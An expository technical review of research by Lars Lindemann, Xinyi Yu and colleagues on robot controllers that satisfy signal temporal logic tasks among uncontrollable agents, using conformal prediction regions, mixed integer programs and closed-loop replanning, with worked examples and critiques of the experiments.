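# Lars Lindemann's work on controlling robots among agents they cannot control: signal temporal logic and conformal prediction

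## The control problem and the earlier safe planning work

Mobile robots and self-driving cars often have to carry out timed tasks near people and vehicles that they cannot command. For example, a service robot may have to reach a doorway a few seconds from now while keeping its distance from every pedestrian. Its controller sets the robot's speed and steering, but the outcome also depends on how the pedestrians move. The pedestrians are uncontrollable agents, meaning that their behaviour affects the task but the controller cannot command them. Often the controller cannot learn their intentions either, because communication is unreliable, one-way or absent.

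*Signal temporal logic control synthesis among uncontrollable dynamic agents with conformal prediction* (2026), by Xinyi Yu, Yiqi Zhao, Xiang Yin and Lars Lindemann, presents a controller for a robot moving among agents it cannot control. The work was first posted in December 2023. A learned model forecasts where the agents will go, and conformal prediction, a statistical technique, puts error bounds around the forecasts. An optimizer then looks for controls that fulfil the task for every movement within those bounds. Most earlier methods for such tasks relied on cooperative agents, used simplified models of the agents, such as linear motion or Gaussian noise, or gave no safety guarantee. Yu and her co-authors wanted a guarantee without assuming a model of the agents. The user chooses a failure probability δ, and the robot must complete its task with probability at least 1 − δ.

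Lindemann, a control theorist, worked at the University of Southern California until 2025 and is now at ETH Zurich. In *Verifiable AI-Enabled Autonomous Systems with Conformal Prediction*, a talk for the Guaranteed Safe AI seminar series, he recommends conformal prediction over "inefficient and conservative model-based verification techniques". Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues explain these problems in their survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024, revised August 2025). Checking a property of a neural network for every possible input is NP-hard, so exact methods are too slow for large networks, while the faster approximate methods are so conservative that they fail to certify networks that are safe. For pedestrians, nobody has a reliable mathematical model to check. Conformal prediction needs only recorded data, but its results hold with a chosen probability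 rather than in every case.

### Writing a timed task as a formula

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a formal language for tasks with time windows. Let $x$ be the robot's position, $Y$ a pedestrian's position and $a$ the doorway, all in metres, and let time run in whole steps. One short task is then

$$\varphi = F_{[4,\,6]}\big(\|x-a\| \le 0.5\big) \;\wedge\; G_{[0,\,6]}\big(\|x-Y\| \ge 1\big).$$

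$F$ stands for "eventually" and $G$ for "always". The formula requires the robot to be within half a metre of the doorway at some step from 4 to 6, and to stay at least a metre from the pedestrian at every step from 0 to 6.

The two conditions in brackets are predicates. A predicate is true when some function of the robot's and agents' states is at least zero. The function is $0.5 - \|x-a\|$ for the doorway and $\|x-Y\| - 1$ for the pedestrian. Because these functions return numbers, one can also calculate the robustness, ρ, which measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates the whole formula. In this calculation, "and" and "always" take the minimum of the values they combine, since all the conditions must hold, while "or" and "eventually" take the maximum, since one is enough.

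Suppose the robot is 1.2, 0.3 and 0.4 metres from the doorway at steps 4, 5 and 6. The doorway predicate has the values −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and "eventually" takes the largest, 0.2. If the pedestrian comes no closer than 1.5 metres, "always" takes the smallest value of the distance predicate, 0.5. The "and" takes the smaller of these two results, so ρ = 0.2 and the robot has fulfilled the task with 20 centimetres to spare. If the pedestrian had come as close as 0.9 metres at any step, ρ would have been −0.1 and the robot would have failed the task, even though it reached the doorway.

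The task horizon T is the number of steps one must observe to decide whether the formula holds. It is 6 here. When time windows are nested, their end points add. Yu and colleagues give the example of $F_{[3,\,8]}G_{[1,\,2]}$ applied to a predicate. The outer window allows the inner formula to be evaluated as late as step 8, and the inner window ends two steps later, so the horizon is 10. They consider only formulas whose windows all end, which keeps T finite.

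The same few operators can express much more structured tasks. In one example from the survey, a robot must return to an agent at regular intervals and also go to it promptly whenever the agent enters a forbidden area. What the robot must do, and when, therefore depends on the agent's behavior.

### Bounding a forecast's error

A trajectory predictor is a learned model that forecasts an agent's future positions from its past ones. Its forecasts will have some error, and a neural network gives no reliable estimate of how large that error is. Conformal prediction uses the predictor's past errors to compute a bound.

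The ingredients are a calibration set, meaning K recorded agent trajectories kept out of the predictor's training, and a nonconformity score, a single number that sums up the predictor's error on one trajectory. The simplest score is the distance between the predicted and the true position at some fixed later step. Call the K calibration scores $R^{(1)}, \dots, R^{(K)}$, and let $R^{(0)}$ be the score on the new trajectory that the robot is about to face, which nobody knows yet. The aim is a number C with

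$$\mathrm{Prob}\big(R^{(0)} \le C\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

C is the $p$th smallest calibration score, where $p$ is $(K+1)(1-\delta)$ rounded up to a whole number. With 99 trajectories and δ = 0.05, C is the 95th smallest error.

This works because the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 scores if they are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. The new score is therefore among the $p$ smallest of all K + 1 with probability at least $p/(K+1)$, which is at least 1 − δ by the choice of $p$. It is among the $p$ smallest exactly when it is no larger than the $p$th smallest calibration score, which the engineer can compute in advance.

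The argument does not depend on the predictor's quality or the shape of the error distribution. A bad predictor has large errors on the calibration set, so C is large, but the bound still holds. If $p$ exceeds K, the only valid bound is infinity. A finite bound requires K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ, which means at least 19 calibration trajectories for δ = 0.05 and 99 for δ = 0.01.

The method can fail if its data are not exchangeable. Independent recordings from the same distribution are exchangeable, but successive positions of a single walker generally are not, so each recorded trajectory contributes one score rather than one per step. Exchangeability also fails for trajectories used to train the predictor, because its errors on them tend to be too small, and for recordings from a simulator whose pedestrians move differently from real ones.

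The probability 1 − δ is an average over calibration sets as well as new trajectories. If many laboratories each recorded 99 pedestrians and computed their own C, at least 95 percent of new pedestrians across all the laboratories would stay within the bound. A laboratory that happened to record unusually predictable people would get a C that is too small, and its coverage would stay below 95 percent for as long as it kept that calibration set. In the survey, Lindemann and colleagues show that for continuous scores this coverage follows a beta distribution centred near 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, that distribution implies a standard deviation between laboratories of about two percentage points with 99 trajectories and about 0.7 with 999.

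A user who wants assurance about one particular calibration set can get it by taking a higher quantile. One version of the correction adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/(2K)}$ to the level 1 − δ, where β is the accepted chance of an unlucky set. With K = 1,000 trajectories and β = 0.01, the level rises from 95 to about 99.8 percent, which is much more conservative. The survey uses only the average guarantee.

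### The planner of 2022–23

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, had already used these bounds to steer a robot, for a simpler kind of task than an STL formula. Theirs was a single condition $c(x_t, Y_t) \ge 0$ that must hold at every step up to T, with probability at least 1 − δ for all steps together. For collision avoidance, $c$ can be the distance between robot and pedestrian minus half a metre. Planners of the time that used forecasts had no valid guarantee unless their designers made strong assumptions about the predictor or about the agents' distribution. This one took any predictor and any distribution, provided that the robot's own movements do not change how the agents behave. (Real pedestrians step aside, so this holds only approximately; the later section on the limits of the guarantee returns to it.)

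The planner first computes a separate bound for each time step. For the forecast $\hat Y_{\tau|t}$ of step τ made at step $t$, the score is the forecast error $\|Y_\tau - \hat Y_{\tau|t}\|$, or the largest such error over the agents if there are several. Conformal prediction turns the calibration scores into a radius $C_{\tau|t}$, and the ball of that radius around the forecast is the prediction region. The robot has to be safe at all T steps, so all T regions must hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The planner therefore computes each region at the stricter level δ/T. Each region then fails to contain the true position with probability at most δ/T, so by the union bound (Boole's inequality), the probability that at least one region fails is at most T × δ/T = δ.

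The union bound is valid however the errors at different steps depend on one another, but it adds up the failure probabilities as if failures never overlapped. In practice they do, since a pedestrian who turns unexpectedly at step 5 will probably be off the forecast at steps 6 and 7 as well. This makes the prediction regions larger than necessary. With 2,000 calibration trajectories, δ = 0.05 and T = 20, the radius for a single step at level δ would be the 100th largest error in the set. At level δ/T it is the 5th largest, so a few odd trajectories decide the size of the region. In the survey, Lindemann and colleagues call this approach naive, and the STL method replaces it with one joint score.

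To use the regions, the planner relies on the Lipschitz constant L of $c$, a limit on how fast $c$ can change as the agent moves: shifting the agent by a distance $d$ changes $c$ by at most $Ld$. The optimizer therefore plans against the forecast, with a margin:

$$c(x_\tau, \hat Y_{\tau|t}) \ge L\,C_{\tau|t}.$$

If the true position lies inside the region, it is at most $C_{\tau|t}$ from the forecast. The value of $c$ can then fall by at most $L\,C_{\tau|t}$, so it remains at or above zero. For collision avoidance, $L$ is 1, and the rule amounts to adding the radius to the half metre.

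Lindemann and colleagues proved two theorems about this constraint. One covers an open-loop controller, which computes all controls at the start and applies them without revision. If the optimization problem has a solution at step 0 with the constraint imposed on all T steps, the robot satisfies $c$ throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. Forecasts get worse further into the future, so the regions for late steps can become so large that the robot takes a long detour or no solution exists.

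The closed-loop version is a form of model predictive control (MPC). At every step the controller observes the agents again, makes new forecasts, solves the problem over the next H steps, applies only the first control and repeats. The robot's actual safety therefore depends only on the regions one step ahead, which are small. There are T of these over the run, one from each step, and the union bound covers them at level δ/T as before. The guarantee still holds with probability 1 − δ, but the robot drives much less cautiously.

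But the theorem holds only if the optimization problem has a solution at every step of the run. The planner does not guarantee recursive feasibility, which means that a solution now implies a solution at every later step. Each new observation changes the forecasts, and the regions with them, so a plan that was fine at step 3 may have no acceptable continuation at step 4. Lindemann and his coauthors considered the assumption reasonable when the agents' positions change little from one step to the next near the end of the planning window, but warned that a very short window could cause trouble. The 2025 revision of the survey still lists the general problem as open.

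### What the tests found

The first test used pedestrians from ORCA, a crowd simulator. Lindemann and his coauthors collected 4,500 trajectories of scenes with three pedestrians, using 2,000 for training, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. They trained a social LSTM, a recurrent neural network that forecasts several walkers jointly, and set δ = 0.05 and T = 20, with eight time steps per second. In 498 of the 500 test trajectories, or 99.6 percent, the pedestrians stayed inside all the regions computed at the start. The theorem guarantees 95 percent, and the difference is roughly the excess expected from the union bound.

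The robot had bicycle dynamics and had to end within 0.25 of its goal while keeping its speed low. The cost, mainly a sum of squared speeds, averaged 414 over the 500 test trajectories for the open-loop controller and 367.1 for the closed-loop one. Replanning therefore reduced the average cost by about 11 percent, and in the plotted run the robot also took a more direct path.

The second test, which was closer to an application, used the driving simulator CARLA. A car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians who had random starting points, goals and speeds. Runs lasted 30 seconds, with two control steps per second and a planning window of five seconds. The open-loop problem had no solution over a task this long. The closed-loop controller violated the safety constraint in 1 of 100 runs, which the authors took as confirmation of their theorem.

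The CARLA result is weaker evidence than that, because the controller differed slightly from the one in the theorem. The simulated car did not move exactly like the bicycle model, so the authors kept the problem solvable by adding slack variables, which let the optimizer breach the safety margin when it cannot meet it. The theorem's proof relies on that margin being met. For a given number of steps ahead, the prediction regions had similar sizes at different times, so the authors used the smallest one at all times, which makes some regions smaller than the calibration data justify. They also computed the regions for T = 30, although a 30-second run has 60 steps, because with only 1,500 calibration trajectories, T = 60 would have made every radius the single largest error in the set. But 60 steps at a failure level of 0.05/30 each add up to 0.10, so even without the other two changes, the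 union bound would give 90 percent for a full run instead of 95 percent.

In practice, the one-step regions contained the true positions 99.985 percent of the time, above the 99.83 percent that the calculation required. One violation in a hundred runs is a good result for the controller as built, but it is also compatible with a true failure rate of around 5 percent. Because the runs used a single calibration set, they could not test an average over calibration draws.

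### Why the planner does not carry over to STL

Yu and colleagues took the forecasts and the calibrated regions from this planner. They could not simply replace $c$ with an STL formula, for two reasons.

One difficulty is that a formula links different times. The 2022–23 planner treats each step separately, so once the robot has been safe at step 5, the controller no longer needs a record of that step. For the doorway task, it does need that record. A robot that has not been at the door by the end of step 5 must be there at step 6, and if it is three metres away and covers one metre per step, no control will complete the task, even though the robot has kept a safe distance from everyone so far. The agents' past matters in the same way. If the robot must be beside a person within three steps of their entering a restricted area, and they entered two steps ago, one step remains. The controller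 therefore has to keep track of this history, and a choice or an event early in the run can leave later optimization problems without a solution. The closed-loop theorem ruled out that possibility by assuming feasibility at every step. This assumption is much harder to make for a timed task, and Yu and her co-authors had to build a repair into their controller.

The other reason is the Lipschitz margin. One could treat the robustness ρ of the whole formula as the function $c$, find its Lipschitz constant, and require ρ on the forecast to exceed that constant times the forecast error. Yu and colleagues judged this too conservative to be practical, and the doorway task shows why. Suppose the prediction regions grow from a radius of 0.2 metres at step 1 to 0.8 metres at step 6. A single margin for the whole formula has to cover the largest error at any step, so the controller would need ρ ≥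 0.8. But the doorway predicate, $0.5 - \|x-a\|$, is never greater than 0.5, and "and" takes the minimum, so ρ cannot exceed 0.5. The optimizer would report that the task is impossible even with the pedestrian a hundred metres away, because the margin for the pedestrian's position also applies to the doorway, which is fixed.

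## Prediction regions that hold for all agents and times together

An STL controller that does not use a single margin for the whole formula needs a prediction region with its own radius for each agent at each time step. Because the formula links different time steps, all these regions must also contain the agents' true positions at once. Yu and colleagues meet both requirements with one nonconformity score per recorded trajectory. They do all of this computation before the robot moves.

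### From recordings to radii

The engineer starts with independent recordings of the agents. Each recording shows all N agents together over T steps and counts as one trajectory. In each of their two simulated case studies, one about room temperatures and one about a robot that follows another, Yu and her co-authors used 500 trajectories for training, 500 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. The offline stage then has five steps:

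1. Train the trajectory predictor on the training set.
2. For each agent $i$ and step $\tau$, find the predictor's largest error on the training set. This is the scale $\sigma_{\tau|0,i}$, where $\tau|0$ marks a forecast of step $\tau$ from step 0.
3. On each calibration trajectory, divide every error by its scale and keep the largest result as the score:
$$R^{(j)} = \max_{\tau,\,i}\; \frac{\|Y^{(j)}_{\tau,i}-\hat Y^{(j)}_{\tau|0,i}\|}{\sigma_{\tau|0,i}}.$$
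4. Let C be the $p$th smallest of the K scores, with $p$ as defined earlier.
5. Give the region for agent $i$ at step $\tau$ the radius $C_{\tau|0,i} = C\,\sigma_{\tau|0,i}$.

An invented example with one agent shows what the scales do. Suppose the largest training errors are 0.5 metres at step 1 and 2 metres at step 10. A calibration trajectory with errors of 0.3 and 1 metre has scaled errors of 0.6 and 0.5. If we ignore the other steps, its score is the 0.6 from step 1, even though the forecast for step 10 was further off. If C is 0.876, the radii are 0.44 metres at step 1 and 1.75 metres at step 10.

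Without scaling, the late errors would nearly always be the largest, so the last few steps would effectively determine C. Every region would then have a radius of about 1.75 metres, four times the radius needed at step 1. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of score, with scales that an optimizer chooses. The radii can differ even more with real predictors. In one of the paper's runs with simulated pedestrians, the radius 20 steps ahead (2.5 seconds) was about 18 times the radius one step ahead.

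### Why the regions hold jointly

The new trajectory's score $R^{(0)}$ comes from the same formula as the calibration scores, so conformal prediction gives $R^{(0)} \le C$ with probability at least 1 − δ. The score is the maximum of the scaled errors, so whenever it is at most C, every scaled error is too. Multiplying a scaled error by its scale, which is positive, gives a distance in metres, and multiplying C by the same scale gives $C\,\sigma_{\tau|0,i}$, the radius of the region. All agents are therefore inside their regions at all steps with probability at least 1 − δ, which is Theorem 1 of Yu and colleagues.

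The errors within a trajectory can depend on one another in any way, because each trajectory contributes only one number. The method does not have to divide δ among the regions, as the union bound does. For continuous scores, Lindemann and colleagues also show that the probability that all the regions hold together is at most 1 − δ + 1/(K + 1). With K = 500 and δ = 0.15, that probability is between 0.85 and 0.852, so it is at most only slightly above 1 − δ.

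The proof requires scales σ that do not depend on the calibration data. If an engineer computed σ from the calibration set, each calibration trajectory would help set the scales for its own errors, so no calibration score could exceed 1. The new trajectory would not affect the scales, so its score could easily exceed 1, and the scores would no longer be exchangeable.

Coverage can then fall far below the intended level. With six calibration trajectories and δ = 0.15, C is the largest score, which would be exactly 1, and each radius would be the largest of six errors. If each trajectory has 64 independent errors, a new trajectory stays inside all 64 regions with probability $(6/7)^{64}$, or about 1 in 19,000, instead of the intended 85 percent. Real errors are correlated, so coverage would fall less, but the guarantee would still be lost.

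Computing the scales from the training set is safe. A predictor's errors on its own training data tend to be too small, which makes the scales too small, but smaller scales raise the calibration scores, so C grows to compensate. Yu and her co-authors say the scales normalize the errors to between 0 and 1, which is strictly true only of the training data.

A single odd training trajectory can inflate σ at one step, which enlarges the radius at that step. Some regions are then larger than necessary, but they all still hold jointly.

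### How much calibration data the method needs

The joint method gives a finite C whenever K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ, however many agents and steps there are. The union bound has to divide δ among TN regions, so it requires K ≥ (TN − δ)/δ. In the room temperature study, T = 32, N = 2 and δ = 0.15. The joint method then needs 6 calibration trajectories and the union bound needs 426. (The published paper calls the joint method "much more data inefficient" in this comparison, but its formulas show the opposite.)

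Six trajectories are too few in practice, however, because coverage would vary widely between calibration sets. Under the beta distribution from the survey, the standard deviation of coverage would be about 12 percentage points with six trajectories and about 1.6 points with 500.

With 500 trajectories, both methods give finite regions. The joint method uses the 426th smallest score, so the 74 scores above it can be arbitrarily large without changing C. The union bound uses the largest of the 500 errors for each room and step. Yu and her co-authors compute σ the same way, but from the training set, so the union bound's radii should be close to σ if the predictor's errors on the two sets are similar. In this study, the joint method's radii are 0.863 times σ, or roughly 14 percent smaller. The joint method therefore reduces the data needed here by much more than it reduces the size of the regions.

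The regions shrink more when the errors have a long tail, because the largest errors are then far above the rest. Cleaveland and colleagues compared their joint score with the union bound on simulated pedestrians and on the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter jet, with a target coverage of 95 percent. The joint score covered 95.6 percent of pedestrian trajectories and about 95.3 percent of flights on average, while the union bound covered 99.5 and 99.3 percent. Cleaveland and colleagues attributed the greater shrinkage for pedestrians to the longer tails of those errors.

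### Covering forecasts from every earlier step

The radii so far belong to forecasts from step 0, which is all an open-loop controller uses. A closed-loop controller makes new forecasts at every step, and the one that Yu and her co-authors designed may rely on any region it has computed so far, old or new. An agent's position at step 10 must therefore lie inside ten regions, one for each forecast from steps 0 to 9. The closed-loop score takes the maximum over all of these forecasts:

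$$R^{(j)}_{\mathrm{CL}} = \max_{\tau,\; s<\tau,\; i}\; \frac{\|Y^{(j)}_{\tau,i}-\hat Y^{(j)}_{\tau|s,i}\|}{\sigma_{\tau|s,i}}.$$

Here $s$ is the step at which the predictor makes the forecast, and $\sigma_{\tau|s,i}$ is again the largest training error for that forecast. By the same proof as before, all regions from all forecasting times hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ (Theorem 5).

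With 32 steps, there are 32 × 33 / 2 = 528 pairs of forecasting step and target step. Two rooms therefore give 1,056 errors per trajectory instead of 64. A union bound over 1,056 regions would need 7,039 calibration trajectories, while the joint method still needs six.

But the larger maximum can widen the regions for forecasts made at step 0. It includes every error in the open-loop score, with the same scale, so no trajectory's score can go down, and neither can C. In the room study, C rises from 0.863 to 1.033, which makes these regions about 20 percent wider than in the open-loop version. In the robot study, they are about 14 percent wider. A closed-loop controller therefore starts with a harder problem than an open-loop one and benefits only later, when newer forecasts have smaller regions.

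### Coverage tests

Yu and her co-authors tested the coverage in both case studies, with a target of 85 percent. In one experiment, they drew 150 calibration trajectories, computed C, and measured the share of 150 test trajectories that stayed inside all their regions. They repeated this 1,000 times and report that the resulting histograms match the target. The other experiment, also repeated 1,000 times, used a single test trajectory each time, and the table gives its results.

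| Case study and version | Errors per trajectory | C from all 500 calibration trajectories | Share of single tests inside all regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms, open-loop | 64 | 0.863 | 0.913 |
| Rooms, closed-loop | 1,056 | 1.033 | 0.871 |
| Robot, open-loop | 20 | 0.876 | 0.854 |
| Robot, closed-loop | 210 | 0.997 | 0.894 |

All four shares are above 0.85, as they should be, but the test is weaker than its 1,000 repetitions make it look. The guarantee is about coverage averaged over calibration sets, so Lindemann and colleagues prescribe in their survey a fresh calibration sample for every repetition. Yu and her co-authors drew each sample of 150 from the same 500 trajectories, so any two samples shared about 45 trajectories on average. Their results therefore mostly describe the coverage for this one set of 500. Both datasets came from simulations, so the researchers could have generated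 new trajectories for each repetition.

The reuse may also help explain the result of 0.913. With 150 calibration trajectories and continuous scores, the expected share is 0.854, and 1,000 independent tests would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. The fixed calibration and test sets add chance variation that raises the standard error to roughly 2.2 points, which makes 0.913 high but not extraordinary.

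### Optimized scales and other shapes

Taking the largest training error as the scale is quick but not necessarily the best choice. Cleaveland and colleagues instead multiply each error by a weight, which is equivalent to dividing by a scale. They choose weights that add up to 1 and make the bound C as small as possible on a separate set of recordings. The exact optimization problem contains many yes-or-no variables, but they proved that dropping these doesn't change the best achievable value.

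Yu and her co-authors extended this method to several agents and ran it on the room study. It took 2.82 seconds, compared with 0.007 seconds for their own scales, and the regions had a similar shape. Cleaveland and his co-authors point out that any non-negative weights that add up to 1 are a valid solution to the original optimization problem, so Yu and her co-authors' objection that the problem may have no solution is not right for the original version. A solver can still be slow or miss the best weights.

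In a pedestrian test by Lindemann and colleagues, both kinds of scale averaged 94.6 percent coverage against a target of 95 percent, and the optimized regions were the smallest. Computing the scales took 0.083 seconds with optimization and 0.00016 seconds without. The scales are computed once, offline, so the extra time hardly matters for small problems, but according to the survey it may grow drastically with longer horizons or more data.

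The regions can also have shapes other than balls. A ball allows the same error in every direction, which wastes space if a predictor judges a pedestrian's direction well but their speed badly. An ellipsoid would fit such errors more closely. If a pedestrian may turn left or right, a ball has to cover both paths and the space between them, while a multi-modal region can consist of separate pieces. Yu and her co-authors chose balls for simplicity, and other shapes require only a different nonconformity score. According to the survey, however, complicated shapes can be hard to use in a controller.

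## Turning the task and the regions into a controller

The controller must find controls that satisfy the formula for every position the agents could take within their regions. Yu and colleagues write this search as a mixed integer program (MIP), an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Most of the whole-number variables are 0 or 1 and record which conditions of the task the plan meets for all of those positions. They use SCIP, a general-purpose solver, to choose these variables and the controls together.

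### From predicates to the whole formula

Let $k$ be the current step. The program has a binary variable $z^\mu_\tau$ for each predicate, with function $\mu$, and each step $\tau$. If $\tau$ is not later than $k$, the controller has already observed the agents, and $z^\mu_\tau$ is 1 exactly when the predicate was true. For a future step, $z^\mu_\tau$ may be 1 only if the predicate holds for the worst agent position $y$ in the region $B_{\tau|k}$:

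$$-\min_{y\in B_{\tau|k}} \mu(x_\tau,y)\;\le\; M\,(1-z^\mu_\tau)-\epsilon.$$

Here ε is a very small positive number and M is a large one. If $z^\mu_\tau = 1$, the term with M vanishes and the worst value of $\mu$ must be at least ε. If $z^\mu_\tau = 0$, the right-hand side is so large that the constraint always holds. This is called the Big-M method. For the doorway task, if the robot is never more than 20 metres from the door, M = 20 is large enough, because neither predicate function can fall below −19.5.

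Suppose the forecast for step 3 puts the pedestrian 1.5 metres from the robot, and the region has a radius of 0.4 metres. The pedestrian could then be as close as 1.1 metres, so the worst value of $\|x-Y\|-1$ is 0.1 and the variable may be 1. With a radius of 0.6 metres, the worst value would be −0.1 and the variable would have to be 0. The doorway predicate does not involve the pedestrian, so it is not tightened, as it would be with a single Lipschitz margin.

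Further constraints combine these variables. For an "and" of $m$ parts with variables $z_1,\dots,z_m$, the combined variable $z$ must satisfy

$$z\le z_i \text{ for every } i, \qquad z\ge 1-m+\sum_i z_i,$$

which makes it 1 exactly when all the parts are 1. For an "or", the constraints are $z\ge z_i$ for every $i$ and $z\le\sum_i z_i$. "Always" is an "and" over the steps of its window, and "eventually" is an "or". In the doorway task, "eventually" combines three variables, "always" combines seven, and a final "and" joins the two results. The program requires this last variable to be 1.

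These combination rules come from *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Raman, Donzé and Maasoumy, 2017), which automated a translation that engineers had done by hand for each problem. The new part of Yu and colleagues' work is the constraint for predicates.

The formula must contain no "not". This excludes no tasks, since one can always move a "not" into the predicates, where it reverses the sign of $\mu$. Without "not", the program only has to ensure that no variable is 1 when its predicate is false. If a variable is 0 although its predicate is true, the program underrates the plan, which is safe. A "not" would turn that 0 into a 1, and the program could then accept a bad plan.

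### Maximizing robustness instead

The yes-or-no encoding accepts a plan even if its worst case barely satisfies the task. If the optimizer minimizes control effort, the objective does not favor a wider margin.

Yu and colleagues therefore give a second encoding, which replaces each binary variable with a number $r$, the worst value of the predicate function in the region. The program combines these numbers using the same minima and maxima used to compute robustness, which gives an $r$ for the whole formula. The user can require $r > 0$, demand a larger margin, or have the optimizer maximize $r$.

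The second encoding is harder to solve because each minimum or maximum requires an extra binary variable for every part it is taken over. These variables mark which part has the smallest or largest value. The doorway task needs 3 + 7 + 2 = 12 of them.

Most of these binary variables are avoidable. Bahari Kordabad, Mamduhi and Soudjani (2026) point out in *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants* that a minimum involves no choice, because it is enough to require one number that is no larger than any of the parts. Only "or" and "eventually" need binary variables, which leaves three for the doorway task.

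### Why the plan succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ

The program fixes the formula's variable at 1, so the optimizer must choose a set of predicates at particular times that together satisfy the formula. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues call such a set an implicant. The doorway task has three minimal implicants, each consisting of all seven distance conditions and arrival at one of the three possible times.

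With probability at least 1 − δ, all agents stay inside their regions at all times. Every predicate in the chosen set is then true, because each holds even at the worst position in its region, and so the formula is true. This single event covers all predicates and times, so a longer formula does not reduce the probability. The optimizer can also use the regions to choose the controls without affecting the probability, because the event depends only on the agents, whose behavior is assumed not to depend on the robot's.

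Yu and colleagues state this as three theorems. By Theorem 2, if the formula's binary variable is 1 at step 0, the task succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ. By Theorem 3, the true robustness under the second encoding is at least $r$ with probability at least 1 − δ, so the task succeeds with at least that probability if $r > 0$. Theorem 4 applies both results to the open-loop controller. If the program has a solution at step 0, applying its controls without revision fulfils the task with probability at least 1 − δ.

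The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the program can reject plans that would succeed often enough. One reason is that an agent can leave its region without causing the robot to fail its task, as when a pedestrian unexpectedly turns away from the robot and the distance predicate still holds.

Another reason is that the optimizer must choose one set of predicates for all positions in the region. Suppose the robot must be beside a person at some step from 8 to 11 if that person is in a restricted area at step 8. Without negation or implication, this becomes "the person is outside at step 8, or the robot is beside them at some step from 8 to 11". If the region for step 8 crosses the area's border, the first condition fails for some positions in the region, so the plan must send the robot to the person. If the robot cannot get there, the program has no solution, even if the person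 will almost certainly stay outside.

### Replacing the worst-case search

The predicate constraint contains a minimization of its own. For every robot position that the solver considers, it would have to search the region for the worst agent position. Yu and colleagues replace this inner search with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that a constrained minimum must satisfy. For one agent with forecast $\hat Y$ and radius C, they are

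$$\nabla_y\,\mu(x,y^*)+2\lambda\,(y^*-\hat Y)=0,\qquad \|y^*-\hat Y\|^2\le C^2,$$
$$\lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda\,\big(\|y^*-\hat Y\|^2-C^2\big)=0.$$

The unknowns are the candidate worst position $y^*$ and a multiplier λ. By the last equation, either λ is zero or $y^*$ lies on the edge of the ball. If λ is zero, $\mu$ must be flat at $y^*$. On the edge, the gradient of $\mu$ must point towards the centre, so lowering $\mu$ further would mean leaving the ball. The solver treats $y^*$ and λ as additional variables and uses $\mu(x,y^*)$ as the worst value.

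This substitution is exact if $\mu$ is convex and differentiable in the agent's position and the radius is positive. The graph of a convex function never rises above the line segment joining two of its points, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and every point that meets the conditions is a true worst case. $\mu$ can depend on the robot's position in any way.

"Keep at least a metre away" has the convex function $\|x-y\|-1$. (It has a kink where the robot and the agent coincide, but $\|x-y\|^2-1$ has the same sign and is smooth.)

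"Stay within two metres" has the function $2-\|x-y\|$, which is concave, so it violates the condition. Yu and colleagues nevertheless use this predicate to illustrate their closed-loop controller. Suppose the robot is at 0 on a line, the agent's predicted position is 1 metre, and the radius is 1.5 metres, so the region runs from −0.5 to 2.5. The worst agent position is 2.5, where $\mu = 2-2.5=-0.5$, so the plan should fail. Both this point and the opposite edge, −0.5, meet the KKT conditions with λ = 1/3, but at the opposite edge $\mu = 2-0.5=1.5$. The solver can use either point. If it uses the opposite edge, it sets the predicate's variable to 1, and the guarantee no longer holds.

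For this predicate, the error can occur only if the robot is inside the region and the radius exceeds one metre. A robot that has to follow an agent is often inside the region, since it aims for the agent's predicted position.

Rewriting a formula to remove "not" can cause the same problem, because reversing the sign of a convex function makes it concave. Requiring convex predicates as well as no negation therefore excludes some tasks that the ban on negation alone would allow.

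Linear predicates avoid the problem, since a linear function and its negative are both convex. Four linear predicates can limit the distance in each coordinate separately, keeping the agent inside a square around the robot. In the example, the predicate for the agent's lead over the robot is $2-(y-x)\ge 0$. Its only minimum over the region is −0.5, at 2.5, so the solver must find it. A limit of 2 metres per coordinate allows a diagonal distance of 2.8 metres, so a task that needs a true distance of at most 2 metres requires a limit of about 1.4 metres per coordinate.

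The temperature study uses only linear predicates, and the robot study limits the distance in each coordinate separately. The printed formula for that limit has a minimum where it needs a maximum, which would make it true at any distance. A plain circular limit is even simpler to handle, because the distance to the farthest point of the region is always the distance to the forecast plus the radius. The engineer can enter the worst value, here 2 − 1 − 1.5, directly and leave out the KKT conditions.

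### Re-planning without losing a valid plan

The closed-loop controller solves the program again at every step, always planning up to the end of the task.

However, a controller that used only the newest regions might have to abandon a good plan. Suppose the robot plans to stop at a certain point at step 6 and must stay a metre from a pedestrian. At step 0, the pedestrian's forecast position for step 6 is 3 metres from that point, and the region around it has a radius of 1.5 metres, so the pedestrian will be at least 1.5 metres away. At step 1, the new forecast is 2 metres away and the radius is 1.2 metres, which guarantees only 0.8 metres. The plan no longer satisfies the constraint, and there may be no other plan that does. Yet if both regions contain the pedestrian's true position, the old one still guarantees 1.5 metres.

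Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, used this observation to repair the 2022–23 planner. At each step, their controller may plan against the least restrictive region issued so far. They call this gradual relaxation, because each new region can add permitted robot positions but never removes any. It requires all regions from all forecasting times to hold at once, so they extended the joint score from the first version of the STL paper. That version's closed-loop guarantee had covered only forecasts one step ahead.

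For a condition that must hold separately at each step, they proved that if the optimization problem has a solution at step 0, it has one at every later step, whatever the agents do. The robot is safe throughout with probability at least 1 − δ.

Stamouli and colleagues compared the two planners in a simulation with three pedestrians, 20 steps and δ = 0.1. In the run they show, the earlier planner classified the target as safe at step 0 but unsafe at step 2, and its problem became infeasible. The new planner's problem stayed feasible to the end. A single run does not show how common this failure is.

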